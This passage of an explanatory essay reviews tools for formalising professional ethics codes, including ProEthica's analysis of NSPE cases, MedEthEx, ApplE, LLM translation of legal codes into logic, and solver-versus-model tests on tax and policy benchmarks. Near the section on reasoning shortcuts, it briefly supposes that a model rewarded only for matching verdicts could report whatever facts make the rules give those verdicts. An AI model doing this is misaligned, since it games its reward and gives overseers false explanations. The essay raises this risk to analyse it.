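The ontology constrains what the model can extract. The program looks up the formal definition of each component and requires the model's output to fit it. If an item matches a concept already in the ontology, the program links the two. Otherwise, it marks the item as new, and a person reviews it. This should help keep the vocabulary consistent. If one case had the obligation "protect the public" and another had "safeguard the community", a program that treated them as unrelated would miss what the cases had in common.

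Rauch also proposed two checks on the model's later analysis. One encodes professional norms as constraints that an answer must satisfy. The other makes the model follow a sequence that lawyers use: facts, issues, rules, analysis and conclusion.

Checks of this kind can catch an item of the wrong type, such as a section of the code listed as an action, but they can't establish that an item is true. Suppose the model recorded that Engineer A's client had replied to the warning and rejected it. That state would be valid under the ontology, but the board's account contains no such reply, and the duty to notify the authorities may depend on whether there was one.

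None of the nine components is a ranking of duties. The rules for 89-7 needed a line stating that safety prevails over confidentiality. ProEthica can list both duties and record the word "paramount" as part of a principle, but someone still has to work out that the word settles the conflict.

### Case 24-2, step by step

Case 24-2 concerns the engineer who used AI tools to draft a groundwater report and design documents. NSPE says the board has long supported new technology, provided engineers use it professionally. The board's questions included whether a high-level review of the designs was enough, and whether the engineer had to tell the client about the AI.

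ProEthica extracted 133 items from this opinion according to the component counts, or 134 according to the accompanying text. They included the state "Engineer lacks AI competence", the obligation "Verify AI-generated designs" and the constraint "Cannot certify beyond competence". The program also recorded 12 temporal relations and six causal chains, one of which ran from the engineer's lack of competence to the violation of an obligation. A human reviewer edited five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain.

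The program then found two tensions between principles, including one between efficiency and competence, and two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and checking the designs. It listed six actions the engineer took and five alternatives, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. It classified the case as an "AI competence boundary violation". The reviewer adjusted the program's descriptions of the tensions and approved the classification. A final stage turned all this into an interactive page with a timeline, the decision points, links to the code and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

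A list of alternatives is useful because an engineer under pressure may see only two options, and the best way to handle a conflict of duties is often to avoid it. But both conflicts that Rauch and Weber name are easy to settle, since no engineer could defend an unsafe design by pointing to a deadline. Neither conflict involves confidentiality, although the board found that the engineer had breached II.1.c by uploading the client's information.

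One of the extracted events also looks wrong. ProEthica listed "Client requests AI design", but if the client had asked for AI, the board would hardly have needed to consider whether the engineer should disclose it. The label may be careless shorthand for an ordinary design request. It fits the definition of an event, so the ontology gave no grounds for rejecting it, and the reviewer's only listed change on that pass was to a causal chain. Someone who relied on the summary could conclude that the client had agreed to the use of AI.

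Human review is the main protection against such mistakes, but it may be weak. A reviewer has to compare each of the 133 plausible items with the opinion, which takes longer than reading the opinion. If the reviewer skims the list instead, the procedure has the same fault as the engineer's cursory check of the designs.

Case 24-2 is also easier than a new case would be, because the board has already analysed it. A model can find the obligation to verify AI-generated designs in the board's discussion, whereas an engineer with a new problem can supply only the facts. Rauch and Weber had good reason to choose a decided case, since it lets them check the output and add the case to the collection of precedents. They list an interface for users' own scenarios as future work.

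### Finding the cases that the board cited

Engineers can already search NSPE's opinions by topic, year or keyword without a language model. *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path* (Ingraham and Siegel, 2019) describes the public database, which also links cases to sections of the code. This works well for someone who knows what to search for, but in case 89-7 the board relied on case 84-5, about a client who wouldn't pay for supervision of a dangerous construction site. An engineer who searched for "confidential" would probably have missed that case.

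A more flexible method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. But an embedding of a whole section mixes together everything in that section. Cases 84-5 and 89-7 would have rather different embeddings because one is about a construction site and the other about wiring in an apartment building, even though in both cases an engineer identified a danger and went along with a client who wouldn't deal with it.

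ProEthica makes a separate embedding for each kind of component, so it can find cases with similar obligations but different settings, and a user can see which items produced a high similarity score. Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested this on 119 NSPE cases by checking whether the program found the precedents the board had cited. Their structured methods found those precedents at three to eight times the rate of random selection and did better than embeddings of whole sections.

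How useful it is to do three to eight times as well as random selection depends on how often random selection succeeds. Suppose an opinion cites three of the other 118 cases. Ten random suggestions would include about 8% of the cited cases on average, so a program that does three to eight times as well would find about 25% to 68% of them. With only one suggestion, random selection would pick a cited case about 2.5% of the time, and the better program would do so about 8% to 20% of the time. An engineer might be happy with a program that found 68% of the cited cases, but would learn little from one that was wrong nine times out of ten.

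The board's citations are a sensible standard because they show what the experts considered relevant, but they are imperfect. The board may have overlooked a helpful case, and a program that finds it will lose marks. The board's discussion also often retells the cases it cites, as 97-13 did with 89-7, so a program that reads the discussion can find traces of the answer. Finding the cited cases from the facts alone would therefore be much more impressive.

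Embeddings may also be too weak a baseline for late 2026. If an opinion averages 2,000 words, all 119 come to about 240,000 words, which some current language models can read in a single prompt. An engineer could give a model the whole collection and ask which cases are relevant. ProEthica might still do better, and its similarity scores would be easier to check, but it would have to outperform this simpler method to justify the extra work.

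### A similar case with the opposite verdict

Finding the right precedent doesn't settle what to do. In the bridge case, a program that retrieved 89-7 would have succeeded by Rauch and Weber's standard. But if it had then copied its verdict from 89-7, it would have given the inspector the wrong advice, because the board cited 89-7 largely to explain why the bridge case was different.

A structured comparison could make such a mistake less likely. It might show that both engineers had a possible obligation to notify the authorities, but that the danger was known in one case and only suspected in the other. A reader would see that difference immediately, but picking it out of a long list is harder, and ProEthica extracted 16 states from case 24-2 alone.

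ProEthica's method might improve a model's advice for other reasons too. It explicitly prompts the model to identify obligations, which the weaker models in TenetBench were especially prone to breach. This happens before anyone requests a decision, so the analysis includes the obligations even if the user's request doesn't suggest them. It might also reduce deference to the user, because the model has to identify the duties before it can dismiss them.

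However, the language model still extracts the facts, and it can take a shortcut when it does. A model that leans towards disclosure when the harm is severe, as many did in ContextAdapt, might read about the police officer's death and record the bridge wall as a known danger. The conclusion could then be wrong even if every later step were correct. SIROCCO avoided this risk because people entered the facts, though people have biases too.

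The published evaluations don't yet show which effect is larger. Rauch wrote that in early tests the system seemed to agree with professional standards better than a language model alone, but gave no figures. Rauch's doctoral dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), reports two studies of the later system. One confirmed the advantage in finding precedents. In the other, evaluators with engineering training judged each of ProEthica's five views of a case helpful for analysing it.

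Those ratings matter because ProEthica is meant to help people deliberate, and a tool that confuses engineers won't do that. But people can find a clear summary helpful even when it contains an error, such as the claim that the client requested an AI design. Neither study measured whether engineers or language models reached better verdicts with ProEthica than without it.

### An ontology beyond one profession

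ProEthica currently covers engineering, and Rauch and Weber plan to extend it to medicine and law. Earlier programs, such as the medical ethics adviser MedEthEx, were also built around one field. *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) attempts an ontology of applied ethics as a whole. One part represents ethical theories, principles and fields such as business ethics. The other represents what happened in a case, including who acted, in what role, with what intention and with what consequences.

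Unlike ProEthica, ApplE has rules that label an action as right, wrong or grey. Its main example is a doctor who prescribes 30 tablets of the opioid OxyContin to a teenager after dental surgery. The doctor wants to spare the patient repeated visits but doesn't fully understand how addictive the drug is, and the large prescription breaches policy. The patient becomes addicted. A rule multiplies scores for a consequence's severity, utility and duration, then adds scores for the doctor's intention, a principle the action violates and a principle it upholds. If the total is below zero, the rule labels the action morally wrong.

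Suppose the addiction scores 3 for severity, −1 for utility and 3 for duration, which multiply to −9. A good intention adds 1, violating a principle subtracts 1, and upholding another adds 1, for a total of −8. The pain relief scores 1 on each of the three features, so the same adjustments bring its total to 2. As written, the rule scores each consequence separately instead of adding the two totals, so one bad enough consequence makes an action wrong under the rule, whatever good it also does. A life-saving operation that left the patient with a permanent disability could count as morally wrong, and so could reporting the wiring in case 89-7 if the client lost enough money.

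Aijaz and colleagues could repair this by adding up all the consequences first. The scores would still be a problem, because someone has to choose them and a different choice can reverse the verdict. ApplE also records the doctor's role but doesn't use it directly in this rule, whereas ProEthica derives duties from the role, an approach that suits professional codes better.

The tests of ApplE mostly checked its technical quality. Software found no contradictions in the ontology, and the ontology returned the expected answers to 20 questions about its contents. The rule also classified the prescription as wrong, but the case description already included the judgment that the doctor was at fault, so this result shows only that the rule can reproduce a known verdict.

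Aijaz and colleagues say their rules should work better when the considerations clearly favour one side. The rules classify an action as morally grey only if the good and bad exactly balance and the intention is neutral, which they concede may be too rigid. For harder dilemmas, they suggest combining the ontology with a learning model or a program that reasons from past cases.

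## How is a professional code turned into rules a machine can run?

People wrote the rules in ApplE by hand, as they did the two rules for case 89-7. Formalisation, or translating a text into statements that a program can reason with, is slow work. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages of law a day and risks burning out. Researchers have tried to reduce this work in two ways. Some collect experts' verdicts on particular cases and have a program find a rule that fits them, which is useful when a code doesn't rank its duties. Others have a language model translate the code.

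### A rule learned from four verdicts

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that uses a rule learned from verdicts to advise on one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and the health worker who recommended it must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The team accepted Ross's view that duties can override each other, but rejected his reliance on intuition to settle conflicts because they thought it would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing.

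MedEthEx scores both options on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Scores range from −2 for seriously violating a duty to +2 for fully satisfying it. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, for instance because the patient misunderstands the treatment or is depressed.

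In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +2 for harm, +2 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The experts chose to accept the refusal. Subtracting the rejected option's scores from the chosen option's gives −4, −4 and +3. The table shows these differences for all four training cases.

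| Treatment refused | Reason for refusing | Verdict | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection | Religious belief | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine that only eases a virus's symptoms | False rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | Denial of having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth | Depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

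The program then used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The negative examples were the same four cases with the options swapped. Under the resulting rule, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some avoidable harm or give up a large benefit. Otherwise, the health worker should accept the refusal.

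This rule also covers cases outside the training set. Suppose the patient with the infection refuses the antibiotic because of a false rumour instead of a religious belief. Accepting the refusal now scores +1 for autonomy, so the differences in favour of trying again are +4 for harm, +4 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. One part of the learned rule favours an option that is at least 1 point better on harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy, whatever the benefit. Trying again meets that test, so changing the reason for the refusal reverses the verdict. The scoring allows 18 cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), and the rule gives a verdict for each, favouring trying again in seven and accepting the refusal in eleven.

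Anderson and colleagues considered giving each duty a fixed weight but thought this couldn't express how the duties relate. Their own training cases support this. If *h*, *b* and *a* are the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy, the chemotherapy verdict requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, or *h* + *b* > *a*. The antibiotic verdict requires 4*h* + 4*b* < 3*a*, or *h* + *b* < ¾*a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. However, this result depends on the scale. Fixed weights could reproduce the whole rule if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2.

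The rule is less reliable outside the 18 cases. Suppose two options are equal on benefit and autonomy, but one is one point better on harm. One part of the rule allows the preferred option to be a point worse on harm, so it ranks each option above the other. The team described this part as somewhat speculative and intended to revise the rule whenever they found a counterexample.

MedEthEx also leaves the hardest question to its user, who must decide, with the help of a series of questions, whether a refusal is fully autonomous before the program can apply its rule. In NSPE's bridge case, an engineer would also have to decide whether a suspected defect near the site of a fatal crash scored 0 or +2 for preventing harm, and only arithmetic would remain after that. A later medical adviser, *METHAD*, starts from the same principles of biomedical ethics but replaces the logical rule with a network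 of causal links between features of the case.

### Learning the rules that a code leaves out

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that checks whether customer service agents, human or artificial, follow their company's code of conduct. The program combines learned rules with written ones. Such codes consist largely of principles like honesty and confidentiality, whose meaning varies with context. The team thought it "quite difficult if not impossible" to define these principles so that a program could apply them deductively.

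The program therefore starts with only the clear parts of the professional code. A programmer writes these in answer set programming, a language in which a solver works out what follows from rules and facts. The solver can treat a statement as false if nothing supports it. When the rules don't settle a case, a human supervisor labels it as ethical or unethical, and the program uses inductive logic programming to learn a new rule.

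In the team's example, a customer asks about a product's features, and the agent replies that the product is environmentally friendly. The program has learned a rule that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that isn't relevant to the question. It has no information about relevance, so it treats the slogan as irrelevant and flags the answer. If someone then adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the program no longer flags the answer.

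Treating missing information as false is safe for some facts but not for others. An engineer with no record of a client's consent should assume that the client hasn't consented. But if Engineer A's file didn't mention whether the wiring could hurt anyone, a program with the same default would treat the wiring as harmless and advise silence. The programmer has to choose a default for each fact, and the professional code rarely gives guidance.

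Dyoub and colleagues tested their prototype on only a very small set of examples, and it could translate only simple sentences into logic. The prototype is a useful illustration of how to extend a code case by case, but it provides little evidence that the learned rules would be good.

### Translating a consumer code

In 2022, *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* described completely automated processing of legal texts as "currently out of scope". Language models have since changed this. Horner, Governatori and colleagues had several models translate the complaint-handling sections of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into Governatori's defeasible deontic logic.

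A model split the text into 22 short snippets, because details tended to get lost in long passages. Each model under test then received a snippet with three worked examples and instructions to name the relevant facts, set out the if-then structure, identify what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and write the rules. One snippet allows a supplier to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. A good translation of this snippet contains a general ban on closing complaints and a separate permission for each exception.

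The researchers compared the results with 52 rules written by experts. A rule counts as a match in the table only if its conditions and conclusion both have the same meaning as those in the expert version.

| Model and method | Rules written | Matches | Share of its rules that match | Share of expert rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| o3, one snippet at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
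| GPT-4o, all snippets at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after training on 44 other snippets | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

In this comparison, the models always correctly distinguished obligations, permissions and prohibitions, but they had more trouble with conditions. Of the 47 rules that GPT-4o wrote one snippet at a time, 42 had the same conclusion as an expert rule, but only 32 also had the right conditions. This is a serious weakness for professional codes, because the conditions contain the exceptions. The rule "Engineers must not disclose clients' information" is easy to extract, but a program that used it without its exceptions would give the wrong answer in case 89-7.

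Some errors would be hard to notice by reading the rules one at a time. One incomplete translation of the snippet on closing complaints listed all the permissions but omitted the ban. Most models also named the same fact differently in different snippets, using variants such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days" where the experts consistently used "resolvable15Days". A person can see that these names mean the same thing, but a solver treats them as unrelated. Giving a model a list of the names it had already used led it to reuse them in the wrong places. ProEthica links each item to a shared ontology, which is meant to prevent this kind of inconsistency.

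The scoring also counts some good translations as errors. In one snippet, suppliers have to explain their procedures to customers who are unhappy with the timescale or who want urgent treatment. The experts' rules left out the second group, so some models lost marks for including it. GPT-4o and o3 are also old by now, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

One worked example in the instructions covers a confidentiality clause. The clause bars suppliers from disclosing personal information without the customer's consent, "except as required to manage a Complaint" with the industry ombudsman. The example turned this exception into an obligation to disclose whenever the ombudsman asks, like an engineer's duty to reveal a danger. On a more cautious reading, the exception only permits disclosure, as a lawyer is permitted to reveal a danger, and any obligation has to come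 from somewhere else.

The choice of logical notation also matters. In *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, Sileno and Marino had models translate 48 simple scenarios into a formal notation, back into English, and then into the notation again. With GPT-5 mini, the two English versions were more alike for one notation than for another (0.82 against 0.64 on a similarity score). When they supplied only a formal description of the notation's structure, the two formal versions agreed best but the English versions agreed worst, so a model can translate consistently without preserving the meaning. The experiments were preliminary, and neither notation came with a solver.

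### Obligations in three EU regulations

A second study covered much more text but aimed for less detail. In *Lost in EU Regulation?*, Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025) extracted obligations from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Their program searches for words such as "shall" and "must" and passes each matching sentence to the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The model decides whether the sentence imposes an obligation. It then identifies who has the obligation, what they must do and to what, who benefits, what standard they must meet and under what conditions the obligation applies. The program links the results in a searchable graph.

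The filtering step is necessary because legal drafters also use "shall" to define terms and assign powers. The model classified 1,402 of 1,651 candidate sentences as obligations or prohibitions, so the keyword search alone would have included the other 249. If the model misclassifies a definition as an obligation, the next step tries to identify who has the duty in a sentence that doesn't impose one.

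Four legal experts checked samples of 30 sentences from each regulation, with two experts on each sentence. They accepted 84% of the classifications. Accuracy on the parts of an obligation was 91% for the required action and 90% for the person responsible, but 70% for the conditions. Accuracy on the GDPR's conditions was only 45%, with a margin of error from 29% to 62%.

That last figure mostly reflects disagreement between the two expert evaluators rather than a failure of the model. Dal Pont and colleagues counted an answer as wrong whenever the evaluators disagreed, and on the GDPR's conditions the two agreed only 48% of the time. Both accepted 45% of the answers, so both rejected only about 3%. They may have disagreed about the law or about what the study meant by "condition", a term the team admits it defined too broadly.

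The model did best on the AI Act, getting 89% of the conditions right, but the researchers had written their instructions and examples mainly with that regulation in mind. A team that used the same instructions to formalise an engineering code would probably get results closer to those for the GDPR. People still check the results in newer work, such as *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026).

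### What the translator has to decide

Experts disagree about how to turn a legal text into rules. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The coders agreed on only about 3% of the rules, even when rules with the same meaning counted as matches. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A model that matches 69% of one team's rules may therefore do about as well as another expert would, although the two experiments used different texts and measures.

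One reason for such disagreement is what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture, meaning that the application of a word like "reasonable" is not fixed in advance. The telecommunications code has less of this problem where it sets limits such as 15 days. But in the bridge case, NSPE's board approved of the engineer's silence only if the agency acted "within a relatively short period of time". A programmer could write "30 days", and the solver would then give a definite answer, but it would be applying a rule that the board never made. The programmer could instead make "was the delay short enough?" a yes-or-no question, but a person or a language model would then have to answer it.

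Either choice can be sensible. A number is easier to apply consistently and makes it clear to engineers whether they comply, and a profession could choose to adopt one. But it is a problem if a programmer or a model picks the number while appearing only to translate the professional code.

Cross-references cause a different problem. The models in the telecommunications study correctly translated a reference to another clause as a condition, such as "the supplier has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)". But they never connected this condition to the rules for that clause, so it could not become true and the exception never applied. The exception in section II.1.c of NSPE's code also depends on what the rest of the code requires. If a model translated the exception as "the code requires disclosure" and no other rule specified when that was true, the program would require Engineer A to stay silent.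 A careful human translator would struggle too, because the board had not made clear which other provisions the exception referred to.

Codes also often leave priorities unstated. Horner and colleagues omitted the ranking of rules because few passages in their text called for one. But even the ban on closing complaints has to rank below its exceptions, and anyone translating NSPE's code would have to infer a ranking from the word "paramount". The study of EU regulations left out contrary-to-duty obligations, which are the duties someone has after a breach. So neither program could have produced a complete set of rules for Engineer A, which would include what to do after staying silent until the sale.

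Someone who knows which of two rules should take priority can still encode that priority backwards. *Bridging Ethics and Law in AI Systems with a Structured Rule Language* (2025) proposes a simple language in which ethicists and lawyers could write rules themselves. In its main example, a medical system needs a patient's consent to disclose data except in an emergency. As printed, however, the rule makes the consent requirement override the disclosure rule *if* there is an emergency, the opposite of the explanation beneath it. The mistake is easy to miss because the line contains all the right words, but testing the rule on an unconscious patient who cannot consent would expose it.

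### Right verdicts from wrong symbols

Even if a profession has agreed on a correct set of rules, a neuro-symbolic system, which joins a trained neural network to explicit rules, can go wrong by attaching the wrong meaning to a symbol. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. In their example, a self-driving car has a network that detects pedestrians and red lights, and a fixed rule that the car must stop if the network detects either. Developers train the network only on whether the car should have stopped. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights will still lead to the right decision every time. But if the developers later add a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the same network could cause the car to hit someone.

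The same thing could happen with confidentiality. Suppose an engineer may disclose information if the client consents or the law requires it. A network identifies which of these two facts hold in each case, but its developers train it only on whether disclosure was allowed. If it swaps the two, reporting consent when the law requires disclosure and a legal requirement when the client consents, it still gives the right verdict in all four combinations. More cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal the swap. Now suppose the profession adds a duty to notify clients of any disclosure they haven't consented to. The system would fail to notify the clients who hadn't consented, and would notify some who had.

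This shortcut may not produce wrong answers until the rules change, whereas those that Geirhos and colleagues collected eventually do so on suitable test cases. It still produces false explanations, because the system would justify a disclosure by citing consent that the client never gave. That undermines one of the main reasons for using explicit rules, which is that people can inspect them.

The most direct remedy is to train the network on the intermediate facts as well as the verdicts, but people have to label those facts. Marconato and colleagues also describe a way to reduce the labelling. Developers train five to ten networks that all give the right verdicts, using a method that favours different interpretations of the symbols. If the networks give different answers about whether a client consented, the verdicts alone haven't settled the meaning of "consented", and a person can label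 those cases first.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. A model has already learned a lot about the word "consent" before anyone connects it to a solver, so a complete swap should be unlikely. But Marconato and colleagues cite work in which language models wrote programs that scored well despite badly grounded symbols, and they say the theory doesn't yet cover such models. The risk would presumably grow if developers rewarded a model only for reaching the review board's verdicts, since it could then learn to report whatever facts made the rules produce those verdicts.

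### Cheaper formalisation

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, has become much cheaper. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, describes it as having been too expensive for almost everyone. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take years of expert effort. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Together with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, these results make it hard to argue that professional codes are too long or too numerous to formalise.

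Unlike professional codes, the libraries already had tests that feed them large numbers of inputs to see whether they crash, and "does not crash" needs little interpretation. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the programs met them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover only particular ways into each library, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer.

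NSPE's opinions are the nearest thing an engineering code has to such tests. A team could translate the code into rules, enter the facts of each opinion and check whether the rules reproduce the board's conclusion. A mismatch might mean that the translation is wrong, that the opinion is out of date, or that the board relied on something the code doesn't contain. People would have to work out which, and enter the facts without letting the board's conclusion influence them.

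Because translation takes little effort, it is also practical to formalise the same code many times. Ten independent translations of the clauses behind case 89-7 could each be run on all 1,024 combinations of facts. Verdicts that agreed could still be wrong, since the models might share a misreading, but each disagreement would give the profession a specific case to decide. If Engineer A were released from confidentiality under II.1.c in half the translations but not the rest, the board could settle the matter by stating which provisions the exception covers.

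## When does a logic solver do better than the model alone?

The best evidence comes from tax law and written policies, such as airline baggage rules, rather than from professional ethics. Comparing a solver with a model requires cases with agreed answers, and tax law has plenty of them. Experts have also translated part of the US tax code into logic by hand. How far the results apply to Engineer A depends on how similar the tasks are.

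### From a sentence to a verdict

Most of these systems work as the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. A language model translates the problem into a formal language, and a solver derives the answer. The formal language is often Prolog, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. The solver answers a question by working backwards from it through the rules until it reaches the facts.

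*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) translates the sentence "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" into four facts: there is a marriage, Alice is a party to it, Bob is a party to it, and it began on that date. In case 89-7, the model would have to produce facts such as "the client refused to act", and the solver would then apply the two rules and the ranking. The solver has only these facts, so a detail the model leaves out can't affect the verdict.

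The dataset, called SARA, covers nine sections of the tax code, which the researchers simplified so that they refer only to one another. The researchers wrote two cases for each provision, one in which it applies and one in which it doesn't, for a total of 276 yes-or-no questions. Another 100 cases ask how much tax somebody owes. The researchers translated all the rules and cases into Prolog by hand, and the solver answered every question correctly. The rules are therefore enough to decide every case in the dataset, if somebody translates the facts correctly.

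These tax rules are structured much like a professional code. A section usually states a general rule and then lists exceptions, and many provisions depend on definitions elsewhere. For example, people who are legally separated under a divorce decree don't count as married. But the dataset leaves much less to judgment than NSPE's code does. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests that includes SARA, notes that real questions about statutes usually don't have strictly yes-or-no answers.

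### Changing the numbers

A model that has seen SARA in training might remember the answers. To find out, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (*Reasoners or Translators?*, 2026) changed the numbers in the cases, the rules, or both, and then compared two methods. In the direct method, the model read the rules and the case and answered the question. In the Prolog method, the model translated only the case, and a solver applied the rules the experts had written.

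The next table gives GPT-5's scores in per cent. In the first task, the model judges whether a claim involving a calculation is true, such as that someone's exemption is a certain amount. In the second, it gives the exact tax owed.

| Task | Method | Original | Case numbers changed | Rule numbers changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a claim | Direct | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Judge a claim | Prolog | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
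| Give the exact tax | Direct | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| Give the exact tax | Prolog | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

When judging claims, GPT-5 lost 25 percentage points with the direct method and none with Prolog. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99% to 75% with the direct method and stayed at 98% with Prolog. Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute much of the fall to memorisation. They asked the models to pick out the original wording of a SARA case from near-identical versions. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. GPT-4o was one of the few models whose direct score on the claims did not fall, though it had started at only 80%.

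However, the new claims may also have been harder to judge. In the original dataset, wrong claims could be far from the truth, such as an exemption of $0. When the researchers changed the case numbers, they created wrong claims by moving the correct tax up or down by 1% to 5%. If the correct tax is $20,000, a model that estimates roughly can reject a claim of $0 but may accept one of $20,400. Changing the rules can have a similar effect by making a correct claim slightly wrong. A solver calculates exactly, so small errors are no harder for it to detect than large ones.

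The exact tax amounts provide a check, since nobody supplies a claim for the model to accept or reject. GPT-5's direct score on these fell by only six points, from 80% to 74%. Harder wrong answers could therefore explain a good part of the 25-point fall. They can't explain all of the solver's advantage, because Prolog still scored 15 points higher than GPT-5 alone on exact amounts when both sets of numbers had changed. (Its rise from 83% to 89% may be chance, as there were only about 100 cases.)

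The solver had two other advantages. Experts had written its rules, which removed the hardest part of formalisation. The researchers produced the new answer key by running those same rules. If the English version of a rule differed from the Prolog version, the model, which read the English, would be marked wrong.

The result still matters for professional codes because they change over time. A model may have memorised an old version of a clause, along with many discussions of it, and keep following that version when the prompt contains a new one. A solver uses only its current rules, so it can't apply the old clause once someone has replaced it.

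### Who writes the rules?

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested how much the expert rules contribute. They had models answer SARA's 100 questions about tax owed directly, by writing both the rules and the facts in Prolog, or by writing only the facts. When the models wrote only the facts, they also saw the five most similar cases with correct translations. The researchers compare these cases to persuasive precedents because the cases show how earlier translators applied the terms in the rules.

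| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Writes facts, with expert rules and examples | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| o3 | Answers directly | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Writes facts, with expert rules and examples | 81 | 13 | 6 |

Both models did better with the solver than alone when they were given expert rules and examples. When they had to write the rules too, o3 improved but GPT-5 got fewer answers right. The solver was the same throughout, so the difference came from what the models wrote.

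The last column may matter as much as the first, because a program that contains a mistake often fails to run, and the system can then pass the case to a person. Direct answers came with no such warning. Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only if two methods agreed on it. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match the result from the expert rules, the system answered 47 of the 100 questions and got all 47 right. An engineer might reasonably prefer a tool like that to one that always answers and is often wrong. But agreement is less reassuring if the model has misread the facts, because it will probably make the same mistake with both methods.

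Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *DeonticBench*, which also required models to write the rules themselves. They collected 6,232 tasks from SARA, airline baggage policies, state housing law and US immigration appeals, and tested models on a hard subset from each source. The next table gives GPT-5.1's scores. The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the others use a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to both possible answers.

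| Task | Direct | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 16 | 44 | 33 |
| Baggage fees | 28 | 40 | 52 |
| Housing law | 18 | 41 | 47 |
| Claims about tax | 54 | 20 | 29 |
| Immigration appeals | 72 | 66 | 61 |

Prolog helped GPT-5.1 with tax owed, baggage fees and housing law but made it much worse on the claims about tax. Other models showed different patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got 41% of the questions about tax owed right directly and only 22% with Prolog. The subsets contained between 28 and 80 cases, so most of the scores have margins of error of 10 to 20 points. The housing questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.1 scored well below that without Prolog and still slightly below it with Prolog.

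The benchmark may favour the solver because it probably leaves out cases that are hard to translate into Prolog. The researchers had a language model write a reference program for each case, and they discarded the case if the model failed twice to produce a program that ran and gave the right answer.

Dou and colleagues also examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong with Prolog on every attempt. In more than 90% of the housing law cases, the models had chosen the wrong rule or misinterpreted a rule. In the questions about tax owed, the most common error was recording a fact incorrectly, such as someone's filing status. Arithmetic errors were the most common only in the baggage cases. A solver can't correct a program that contains the wrong rule or the wrong facts.

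The immigration appeals are the closest of these tasks to a review board's work. An appeals office decides whether a person meets several criteria that require judgment, and the model predicts whether the office accepted the appeal. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on these without a solver, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

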